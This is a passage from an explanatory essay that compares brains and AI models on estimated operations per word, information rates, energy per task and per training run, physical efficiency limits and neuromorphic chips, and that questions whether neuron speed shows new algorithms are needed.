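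Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, give the brain's maximum as 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second by one method and 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> by another. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) contains the same figures and shows how the first is calculated. It counts 1,000 to 10,000 operations for each spike a neuron sends, and assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate that the pause after each spike permits. At a more realistic one spike a second, the same method would give about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, in line with the lower estimates.

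Copying a brain in detail is a different task from matching its abilities. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a 2008 study estimated that a copy would need between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second.

### How a count can reach 10<sup>21</sup>

Synapses sit on the neuron's branching input fibres, called dendrites, which do some processing of their own. Suppose a simulation updates each neuron 200 times a second, and a neuron has 10,000 synapses and 250 branches. If every update combines each synapse with each branch, and also combines five recent moments at the synapse with five at the branch, the total is

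8.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 200 × 10,000 × 250 × 25 ≈ 10<sup>21</sup>.

A data-centre chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a machine would need a million of them to keep up.

Most of this work is avoidable. Each synapse sits on one branch and has little direct effect on the other 249. A program can compute each synapse's effect on its own branch and then combine the branches, which takes about 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million. It can also keep a running record of each neuron's state, which removes the factor of 25. Most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, and skipping them might cut the work by another factor of ten.

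Together, these changes cut the total about 60,000-fold, to roughly 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. That isn't a reliable estimate of the brain's computation either, since it keeps the other assumptions. But 10<sup>21</sup> is not a minimum, because most of it comes from organising the calculation inefficiently.

### Imitating a single neuron

Better evidence for a high count comes from attempts to imitate one neuron. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network must be to do this. They began with a simple model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A network with one hidden unit predicted the model neuron's spikes almost perfectly, to the millisecond.

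They then turned to a detailed simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, which requires solving thousands of equations. They sent spikes to its synapses and trained networks to predict from the same spikes when it would fire. A network with seven layers of 128 units each gave a good fit. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the range of five to eight layers that Suzuki and colleagues cite. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, gives a figure of 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

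Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses whose response varies with the local voltage. Because of them, the effect of one spike depends on what nearby synapses have just received. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The networks imitated a simulated neuron, not a living one, and human neurons may be harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of the same size predicted simulated human neurons less accurately than simulated rat neurons.

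Carlsmith notes that running such a network for every neuron could take about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model that matches a simulated neuron of this type with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier networks needed millions. If the model has 5,000 parameters and each takes two operations every millisecond, running it for every neuron in the brain would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure.

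The brain may not need all the complexity of its neurons. An engineer who simulated the voltage in every transistor of a pocket calculator might use millions of operations to reproduce one addition. Carlsmith suspects for this reason that counts based on the brain's mechanisms are too high.

### Operations per word

A person who speaks 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds per word. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs

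10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per word.

A language model performs about two operations per token for each active parameter. A word is about 1.3 tokens, so a model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters performs

2 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.3 = 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per word.

The brain therefore performs about 1,500 times as many operations. With Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, the ratio would rise to nearly 5,000. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

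| Assumptions | Brain, per word | Model, per word | Which does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Brain, 1,500 times |
| High brain estimate (10<sup>17</sup> a second) | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Brain, 150,000 times |
| Low brain estimate (10<sup>13</sup> a second) | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Brain, 15 times |
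| Language areas only | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | Brain, 30 times |
| 10,000 hidden tokens | 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Brain, 60 times |
| Language areas, hidden tokens | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | About equal |
| Low brain estimate, hidden tokens | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Model, 1.7 times |
| All three changes | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 6.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> | Model, 90 times |

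The low brain estimate shrinks the gap a hundredfold, but the brain still does more work.

The table's figure for the language areas is based on a guess that they perform 2 per cent of the brain's operations. Counting only these areas leaves out seeing and keeping balance, which a model writing text doesn't do. But it also leaves out work that speaking depends on, such as remembering facts and deciding what to say. The model's count includes all the operations that produce its words, so the fair figure for the brain lies somewhere between the count for the language areas and the count for the whole brain.

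Hidden tokens are a chain of thought that the user doesn't see. A 300-word answer takes about 390 tokens, so with 10,000 hidden ones the model processes 10,390. That multiplies its operations per word of the answer by about 27, but the brain still performs more at the central estimate. The model performs clearly more only if it writes hidden tokens and the estimate for the brain is low.

Even then, the comparison includes thinking time for the model but not for the person. If the person thinks for ten minutes before speaking, the low estimate for the brain comes to 7.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations for the whole answer, again more than the model's 2.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

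Most of these figures suggest that the brain does more total work than a machine for the same result, and none shows that it does less. They are inconclusive, though, because they leave out the computation spent on learning and don't account for differences in the quality of the answers.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister measured human speed by how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. If the actions are equally likely, the base-2 logarithm of their number is the information in bits. Across many activities, Zheng and Meister put the rate at about 10 bits a second.

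A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this is like choosing among about 1,000 strings of letters every second. Most people are slower. Volunteers in a study of 168,000 people, cited in The New York Times (2024), averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second by the same method.

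A typist's fingers might limit their speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, or roughly 2<sup>65</sup>, so taking in one arrangement requires about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives about 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement.

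The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits a second for choosing among responses to as many as 50 for recognising objects. They calculate 13 for English narration at 160 words a minute, but also list 39 for speech in 17 languages.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objected in the New York Times article that the count leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate. But Sauerbrei found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites a published reply by Sauerbrei and J. A. Pruszynski, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025).

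Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, put a number on posture. It took 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, ten times a second:

14 × log<sub>2</sub> 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

This treats every position as an independent choice, but a knee's position now is a good guide to where it will be a tenth of a second later and to what the ankle is doing. The true rate for these positions is therefore lower, though it could still be well above 10.

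Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* why both sides can be right. Someone solving a cube chooses a turn only a few times a second, while muscles, touch and practised movements handle the details. Zheng and Meister count only the choices. Jiang adds that the brain could have a faster internal stream of plans that behaviour doesn't reveal, but that the size of this stream is still unknown.

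Zheng and Meister reply to some other objections themselves, including that people absorb much more than they can report. They consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a narrower range of angles. Narrowing the range from 180 degrees to about 40 conveys only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. They also discuss one person who reportedly memorised patterns of 10,000 random dots at nearly 100 bits a second, but nobody seems to have repeated the result.

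The rate of 10 bits a second measures a person's output, not the computation needed to produce it. If a typist's brain performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it would use 10<sup>14</sup> operations for each bit typed.

### How fast models write

Language models commonly write about 50 to a few hundred tokens a second. At 50, a model writes about 38 words a second. If each character again carries one bit, that is about 190 bits a second, or 19 times the fast typist's rate.

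Hidden tokens can cancel this advantage. At 50 tokens a second, a model that writes 10,000 hidden tokens and then a 300-word answer takes 208 seconds. That is 87 words a minute, or about 7 bits a second, which is slower than the typist. At 500 tokens a second, the same answer takes 21 seconds, at a rate of 72 bits a second.

But the typist is only copying text. A person who spends ten minutes composing a 300-word answer produces 2.5 bits a second, so even the slower model finishes almost three times as fast. A data centre can also run many copies of the model at once, each working on a different answer.

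### Operations that don't compare

All these comparisons of work depend on a conversion rate between spikes and arithmetic operations, and the rate depends on whether a computer is imitating the brain or the brain is doing a computer's job. A computer may need thousands of operations to imitate what a neuron does in a millisecond. A chip multiplies two four-digit numbers in about a billionth of a second, but a person may need a minute to do it on paper, which puts the brain at about 0.02 operations a second on the chip's task.

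In a shorter account of the same work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough, but no particular number of bricks is equivalent to the steel, and a better design might use fewer. In the same way, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second may be enough to match a brain, but that figure need not be the number the brain performs or the minimum a machine would need.

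Machine operations also differ in precision. Ma and Guo count double-precision operations, which use 64-bit numbers, and equate their higher figure to 78,000 graphics chips. AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do many more of these simpler operations per second. If each chip did 10<sup>15</sup> a second, about 6,000 chips would reach the same total.

Reading from memory may limit a language model more than arithmetic does. To write one token, a model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters has to read them all from memory, which is 100 gigabytes at one byte each. At 50 tokens a second, that is 5,000 gigabytes a second for a single user, about as much as a fast AI chip's memory can deliver. The arithmetic takes only 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, or 1 per cent of what the chip can do. A chip that serves many users at once can use each reading for all of them. A brain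 stores its knowledge in its connections, so it has no separate memory to read from. Counting operations leaves out this difference, which affects how much energy each system uses.

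## Comparing energy use

A brain runs on about 20 watts, less than a thirtieth of the power of one data-centre AI chip. A language model can still use less energy than a person to write a short answer, because it finishes in seconds. One person's upbringing takes far less energy than one training run, but the trained model can then work for millions of people. People who claim that the brain is more or less efficient than AI usually rely on one of these comparisons without saying which.

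A watt is one joule per second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules, the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour.

### How the brain spends its power

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses 20 per cent of its energy. It uses only about 5 per cent more energy during demanding tasks than at rest, according to a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025).

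Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, calculated that the cortex uses 44 per cent of the brain's energy, or about 8.8 watts. Spikes use 13 per cent of that, a little over 1 watt. Cells use another 38 per cent to maintain their resting voltages, and nearly half goes to upkeep unrelated to signalling.

Each spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, and more than half of this goes to its effects on receiving neurons. Dividing the energy available by the energy each spike uses gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or one every six seconds. If a strong signal means firing at 50 spikes a second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, and the rest have to stay silent.

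Quanta Magazine gives a much higher average of 4 spikes a second. That can't hold across the whole cortex if Lennie's energy budget is even roughly right. Even assuming that spikes use little energy, 3.1 spikes a second would use more energy than the entire brain has. The higher figure probably arises because electrodes pick up busy neurons more easily than quiet ones.

In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), Levy and Calvert divided energy use differently, separating computation, the work a neuron does to combine its inputs, from communication, which includes sending spikes. They put computation at 0.2 watts and long-distance communication at more than 20 times as much. In their 2021 revision, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they put communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times their new figure of 0.1 watts for computation.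 The estimates changed too much between versions to be precise, but in both, the brain uses far more energy to move signals than to combine them.

### The power of a chip and a server

Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used AI chip, at 700 watts, and the later B200 at about 1,000. A rack of 72 B200 chips draws around 120 kilowatts, about the same power as 6,000 human brains.

The graphics cards that run a model use only part of a server's electricity. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two Nvidia cards of up to 600 watts each. It drew an average of 1,406 watts while running a coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools. The two cards used 56 per cent of this and ordinary processors used 24 per cent. Most of the rest went on fans and on losses in converting the electricity.

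At full speed, an H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules for each. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs the same number on 20 watts, which is 1/35 as much energy per operation. But over the full range of Carlsmith's estimates, the brain could use from three times as much energy per operation as the chip to 1/3,500 as much. Comparing energy per finished task avoids the need to estimate how many operations the brain performs.

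### Energy per task

Someone who writes a 300-word text at 30 words a minute, including time to think, takes 600 seconds. At 20 watts, the brain uses 12,000 joules, or 3.3 watt-hours.

Estimates of the energy a model uses for a short answer now agree fairly well. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models in efficient data centres. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, adjusts the figures to count the same equipment and gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer. The person's brain therefore uses about ten times as much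 energy as the model.

Hidden reasoning removes the model's advantage. Bahi puts an answer with reasoning at 4.7 watt-hours, with a range of 1.1 to 34, though nine of the ten underlying estimates come from a single modelling study. Luo and colleagues measured energy use directly, with a model's reasoning switched on and off. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition, reasoning made the model write 75 per cent more tokens. Energy per token stayed the same, so energy per problem rose by about 75 per cent, to 313 kilojoules (87 watt-hours).

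The competition allows three hours for 15 problems, so a contestant's brain uses about 4 watt-hours on each. The model used 22 times as much when the server handled one request at a time. When the same server handled many requests together, the energy per token fell from 29.8 joules to 0.92. At that rate, the model's 10,506 tokens per problem would take 2.7 watt-hours, less than the contestant's brain uses.

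| Task | Person's brain | Model | Which uses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, about 300 words | 3.3 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Model, by 10 times |
| Answer with hidden reasoning | 3.3 Wh | 4.7 Wh | Brain, by 1.4 times |
| AIME problem, server to itself | 4 Wh | 87 Wh | Brain, by 22 times |
| AIME problem, at the busy server's rate | 4 Wh | 2.7 Wh | Model, by 1.5 times |
| Coding task, server to itself | 20 Wh | 830 Wh | Brain, by 40 times |

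The last row assumes that a software engineer needs an hour. The people who vetted these coding tasks judged that most would take less.

Energy use depends as much on which model is used as on whether a brain or a machine does the thinking. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models that answered more than 80 per cent of AIME problems correctly. They used 1.5 to 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware, counting only the graphics chips.

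Agents use so much energy because they keep re-reading their own work. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy for each kind of token and applied the results to logs of real coding sessions. Bahi reports the estimates as 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million new tokens read and 39 per million tokens re-read from a stored copy. At those rates, a session that writes 50,000 tokens, reads 500,000 new ones and re-reads 10 million would use about 98 watt-hours for writing, 195 for new reading and 390 for re-reading.

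Bahi estimates that a coding agent uses 150 watt-hours on one task, enough to run a brain for seven and a half hours. The agent therefore saves energy only if the task would have taken a person longer than that. The estimate is among the least certain in the database because it comes from personal usage logs, and no company discloses how much energy re-reading uses.

Heavy tasks also make the median a poor guide to total use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10 per cent of requests took about 60 per cent of the energy. Multiplying a typical per-prompt figure by the number of prompts users type would give less than a third of the total. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes the same mismatch between reassuring figures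 for one prompt and large demand from data centres.

### What to include in the count

The person's 3.3 watt-hours could just as well be 0.17 or 17, depending on what we count. The brain uses energy whether or not the person is writing, and the extra effort of writing adds about 1 watt, or 0.17 watt-hours in ten minutes. But a brain can't work without a body, and the whole body uses about 100 watts, or 17 watt-hours in the same time. A 30-watt laptop would add another 5 watt-hours.

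Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours depends less on what is counted. The AI chips account for 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them for 0.06, and idle machines and cooling for about 0.02 each. A narrower method that other studies have used gives a total of 0.10.

The model uses less energy than a whole brain but slightly more than the extra effort of thinking. The whole brain is the better measure for comparing two kinds of machinery, since the extra effort would achieve nothing without the other 19 watts. The extra effort is more useful for deciding whether to use a chatbot, because it is closer to what the person saves when their brain will keep running anyway. The person also has to read the answer, and at 250 words a minute, their brain uses about 0.4 watt-hours to read 300 words, more than the model used to write them.

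### Energy to learn

Twenty years at 20 watts comes to 3.5 megawatt-hours. Few developers publish the energy of a training run, but we can estimate it from the number of operations. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A chip that manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 40 per cent of an H100's peak, would need 2.1 million hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, which took a similar number of operations, so the estimate is reasonable. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, the run uses

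2.1 million hours × 1.2 kilowatts ≈ 2,500 megawatt-hours,

or as much as about 700 people's brains use in their first 20 years. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the same chips would use as much as 24,000 brains. Neither figure includes failed experiments or smaller trial runs.

But a model's training can serve everyone who uses it, unlike a person's learning. If Kimi K2 wrote 10 billion answers, its training would add 0.25 watt-hours to each. That number of answers is plausible, since ChatGPT was already handling a billion messages a day in late 2024. If we spread a person's 3.5 megawatt-hours over a 40-year career of 80,000 working hours, they add 44 watt-hours to each hour of work, or 7.3 watt-hours to our ten-minute text. Counted this way, the person's education uses more energy than the writing, and the model still uses less energy than the person for short answers.

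Running a widely used model, known as inference, takes more energy in total than training it. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites a figure of up to 90 per cent for inference's share of a model's lifetime energy use. Google has attributed about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy use to inference.

Counting only twenty years of a person's energy use is also arbitrary. A baby inherits a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and a child learns a language and a number system that earlier generations worked out. Nobody has a sensible way to total the energy behind all this, and much of it went on finding food and avoiding predators. Including culture wouldn't clearly favour the machine, because a language model learns from text that people wrote. Evolution gives only the person a head start, since a network starts training with random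 weights. But the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify 10<sup>14</sup> synapses one by one. It can supply a good layout and good rules for learning, and the person still has to learn most of the details.

### Where the machine's energy goes

A lightly loaded AI server uses most of its energy for things other than arithmetic. Luo and colleagues found that a busy server used 1/32 as much energy per token as a server handling one request, although the arithmetic per token was nearly the same. At least 97 per cent of the energy used for the single request must therefore have gone on something other than arithmetic, chiefly reading the model's parameters from memory and keeping the server running while that happens.

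According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>−15</sup> joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 million, some 64,000 times more. At that rate, reading the 27 billion two-byte parameters of the model that Luo and colleagues ran would take about 9 joules per token, about half of the 17.5 joules they measured in the graphics cards. The busy server used so little energy per token because up to 20 users shared each reading of the parameters.

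The brain does no such fetching. Lennie's figure for the energy per spike, divided among the 17,500 synapses each spike reaches, comes to about 20 femtojoules of glucose energy per synapse. That is about as much energy as the chip uses for its addition, and it includes delivering the signal. Brains still use a lot of energy to send signals over distance. *Beyond scaling* argues that in both brains and transformers, the energy needed for communication grows faster than the energy needed for computation as the system gets larger.

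Faster chips also use more energy per switch, because they need a higher voltage and the energy to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage. Chips run at somewhat under 1 volt and neurons signal with about a tenth of that, so the difference in voltage alone could account for a factor of 50 to 100 per switch. Slowing down existing chips achieves little of this saving. When Luo and colleagues cut the power limit of each card from 400 to 300 watts, the busy server used 4 per cent less energy per token. When the server handled a single request, energy per token rose 2.5-fold, because the work took three times as long while the rest of the server kept drawing power.

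Lower precision saves energy because the circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. An 8-bit multiplication needs about a sixteenth of the circuitry of a 32-bit one. AI developers have already made much of this saving. Going from 8 bits to 4 would cut the circuitry by perhaps another factor of four and halve the data to move.

The algorithm's contribution to the difference in energy use is the hardest to isolate. A silent neuron uses little energy beyond its upkeep, while a conventional artificial network multiplies by zeros as it would by any other number. Mixture-of-experts models save energy in a similar way to the brain by leaving most of their parameters unused for each token. Google reported that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Software and model design clearly have a large effect, because changes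 in chips over one year could explain at most a small part of that fall.

### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of what physics allows for a device with its size and wiring. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

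joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A switch that used so little would be useless, though, because random heat would flip it constantly. The chance of an error falls exponentially as the energy rises, and Cannell takes about 10<sup>−19</sup> joules as the price of a reliable bit.

Cannell then treats a wire as a chain of tiny switches, each a nanometre long, which must all pay this price to pass a bit along. That predicts 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per bit per millimetre, close to what ordinary wires on chips use. The brain has about a million kilometres of wiring, or 10<sup>18</sup> nanometres. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second, the minimum power is

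10<sup>18</sup> × 10 × 10<sup>−19</sup> = 1 watt.

A similar calculation for synapses gives 0.1 to 1 watt. Synapses work with varying amounts of charge instead of ones and zeros, and each extra bit of precision takes four times as many charged particles to rise above the noise, so eight bits take about 65,000 particles. The 3.5 watts that Levy and Calvert found for communication in the cortex is only a few times Cannell's minimum for wiring.

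The same reasoning explains why the brain is slow. With energy per signal near its minimum, running the same circuit a thousand times faster would take about 10 kilowatts, which would fatally overheat the brain. Energy also limits conventional chips. To simulate a network with as many connections as the brain, a graphics chip would have to move about 10<sup>15</sup> bits of stored weights across 3 centimetres for each update. By Cannell's figure for the energy needed to move a bit, that takes 3,000 joules per update, or 300 kilowatts at 100 updates a second. The brain moves only the neurons' outputs, which are about 10,000 times fewer.

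Critics first objected to the wire calculation. They argued that an electrical signal doesn't need a separate input of energy for each nanometre it travels, and that a wire's losses depend on its voltage, thickness and material. An ordinary network cable can send 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That works out at 2 to 5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit per nanometre, at most a twentieth of Cannell's figure. This shows that Cannell's figure isn't a physical limit, but not that a brain could match the cable, which is far thicker than a nerve fibre.

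The assumed traffic is also doubtful. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes a second, each spike would have to carry more than 60 bits for a neuron to reach 10 bits a second. If a spike carries about 6 bits, the minimum falls to 0.1 watts, and the brain looks ten times less efficient. Levy and Calvert's theory implies more than 7 bits a second per neuron, but only as a momentary rate. They also calculate that a neuron uses about 10<sup>8</sup> times more energy than the simplest physical limit on computing requires. They claim that neurons are efficient once we include the energy used for communication. This is close to Cannell's view, but much weaker than claiming that nothing could be more efficient.

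Even with corrected numbers, the calculation is open to the objection that it takes the brain's signals as given. It estimates how little energy a device could use to send those signals along those wires, not whether thinking requires so many of them. Critics add that energy is a weak constraint on machines. A system that drew 1 kilowatt all year, as much as 50 brains, would cost under $1,000 in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, far less than a salary. Aeroplanes use much more energy per kilometre than birds, but people fly in them because they are fast and fuel is cheap.

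### Brain-like chips

Engineers have tried to copy the brain's main way of saving energy by designing neuromorphic chips that put memory and processing in the same place. Some of these chips also send signals only when something changes, as neurons do.

In 2023, IBM reported that its NorthPole chip, which keeps a network's weights beside the circuits that use them, classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. In 2024, IBM ran a language model with 3 billion parameters across 16 of these chips. They produced 28,356 tokens a second while using 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. IBM calculated that this was about 73 times more energy-efficient than the fastest-responding graphics chip in its comparison.

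That ratio depends on a requirement for very quick responses, which prevents a graphics chip from sharing each memory read among many users. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the busy server's graphics cards used 0.54 joules per token to run a model nine times as large. After adjusting for model size, NorthPole's advantage falls to about 2.5 times. NorthPole's model also used 4-bit weights, while the other model used 16-bit weights, and this could explain all of the remaining difference.

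Intel's Loihi 2 chip is closer to a brain because its artificial neurons exchange spikes. Researchers adapted a language model to run on it and reported, in early results from 2025, that it used about half as much energy as a comparable transformer on a small graphics chip. The model had 370 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Scaling up is the main difficulty. NorthPole has about 200 megabytes of memory beside its processing circuits, so a model with a trillion parameters at half a byte each would need about 2,500 chips, and signals between them would have to travel much farther. The brain fits its roughly 10<sup>14</sup> synapses into little more than a litre by using all three dimensions. A chip is nearly flat, partly because a thick stack of fast circuits would overheat.

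## Does the brain's speed show that new algorithms are needed?

The speed of thought is poor evidence that machines need new algorithms. Current machines are about as fast as people, or faster, on tasks that people do in half a second. The speed of human learning is better evidence, because people learn a language or a new game with far less data than current models use. But the hundred-step rule doesn't support that separate argument.

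The argument from speed needs four premises:

1. The brain is faster than current machines at the same tasks.
2. Parallel hardware does not explain the difference.
3. Learning done beforehand does not explain it.
4. No improvement within current methods could close the gap.

### Testing the premises

The brain is no longer faster than AI models at recognising pictures or producing text. An image model can process a picture in a tenth of the time human vision takes, or less, and a language model can write about 19 times as fast as a fast typist. People are still quicker in some cases, such as when a model writes thousands of hidden tokens before giving a reply that a person could give at once. But the same model can usually answer without those tokens, though less reliably.

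Where people are faster, parallel hardware could be the reason. Pop-out search, naming an object and retrieving an earlier word are all consistent with many neurons making comparisons at the same time. Ruling out this explanation would require showing that the brain does less total work than a machine, but most estimates suggest it does more. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain performs about 1,500 times as many operations per word as a machine.

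Earlier learning is also hard to exclude, because almost every quick human response draws on years of practice. A fair test needs tasks that are new to both people and AI systems. In May 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released results from a benchmark of puzzle games. People scored 100 per cent and the most advanced AI systems scored under 1 per cent, according to Stuff (2026). These scores reflect whether the systems could solve the games, not how quickly they did so. People also bring a lifetime's experience of objects, obstacles and goals to a new game, so the result doesn't show whether their advantage comes from a better algorithm or from earlier learning.

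The last premise covers every method researchers might still try, so the failures of current systems can't establish it. A mathematical proof of a limit could, but the limits described in earlier sections either apply to brains too or disappear once a model can write down intermediate results.

### What the argument showed in the 1980s

Many AI programs of the 1980s applied hand-written rules to symbols one after another. Neurons would need 83 minutes to apply a million rules this way, so Feldman and colleagues were right to argue that the brain can't be running such a program when it interprets a picture. The kind of network they favoured as a model of the brain later became the basis of modern AI.

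However, the speed of neurons never ruled out step-by-step programs on chips. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes how Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used rules and search to evaluate 200 million positions a second. Neurons that evaluated one position every 5 milliseconds would need more than 11 days to do one second of that search, so no brain could play chess this way.

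Designers of neural networks later moved towards shallower, more parallel computation for practical reasons. Burger, Ahmad and Fusi discuss this shift in *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, a 2026 Microsoft podcast. Doug Burger's team at Microsoft had been building hardware for recurrent networks, which had to finish each step before starting the next. The transformer removed that bottleneck. Nicolò Fusi, also of Microsoft, believes that recurrent networks could have learned from the same data well enough, and that transformers succeeded because they use the available hardware efficiently.

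The hundred-step rule still excludes some theories of the brain. If a 100-layer transformer were built from neurons and each layer took 5 milliseconds, it would need half a second per token. It would produce about 92 words a minute, well below the 150 of ordinary speech. If it first wrote 10,000 hidden tokens, its listener would wait 83 minutes for the first word. The brain therefore can't produce quick replies this way, though a chip can because it computes each layer in a fraction of a millisecond.

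### Data and computation over a lifetime

How fast a system answers and how fast it learns are different questions. In comparisons of learning speed, a person's upbringing is the natural counterpart of a training run.

Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about 1.05 billion words, or 1.4 billion tokens, in 20 years. Hardly anyone hears that much. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 11,000 times as many.

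| | Person, first 20 years | Kimi K2's training |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of language | At most 1.4 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| Operations | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> (central estimate) | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Operations per token | At least 4.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.9 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

The brain and the training run differ much less in computation than in data. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the brain performs about a fifth as many operations in 20 years as the training run did. Carlsmith's range runs from a hundredth of that rate to a hundred times it, so the training run may have used anywhere from a twentieth as many operations as the brain to nearly 500 times as many.

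On the central estimate, the brain performs at least 2,400 times as many operations for each token it hears. People may need so little text because they do more computation on each sentence. A learner can often make up for scarce data with extra computation, such as by going over the same example many times. AI developers had little reason to do this while text was plentiful and computation was expensive. But the brain uses much of its computation for seeing and moving, so the 2,400 figure overstates how much it uses for language.

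People also learn from much more than words. If each of the two million or so nerve fibres from the eyes carried one bit a second, they would deliver about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits over 20 years of waking hours. Kimi K2's training text comes to 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> bits, at 16.6 bits per token. A person may therefore take in as much raw data as the model, although most of what the eyes send repeats what they just sent. Vision can't be the whole explanation, since children born blind also learn to talk.

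Games show a similar difference. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on the video game StarCraft II for the equivalent of 200 years of human play. Sublime notes that it could at first play only one of the game's three races, on maps it already knew. Even weak human players can easily switch to a new map. Sublime uses such cases to argue that neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence. The examples are good evidence that networks of that period learned inefficiently, but not that every future network must.

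### The case for a different learning algorithm

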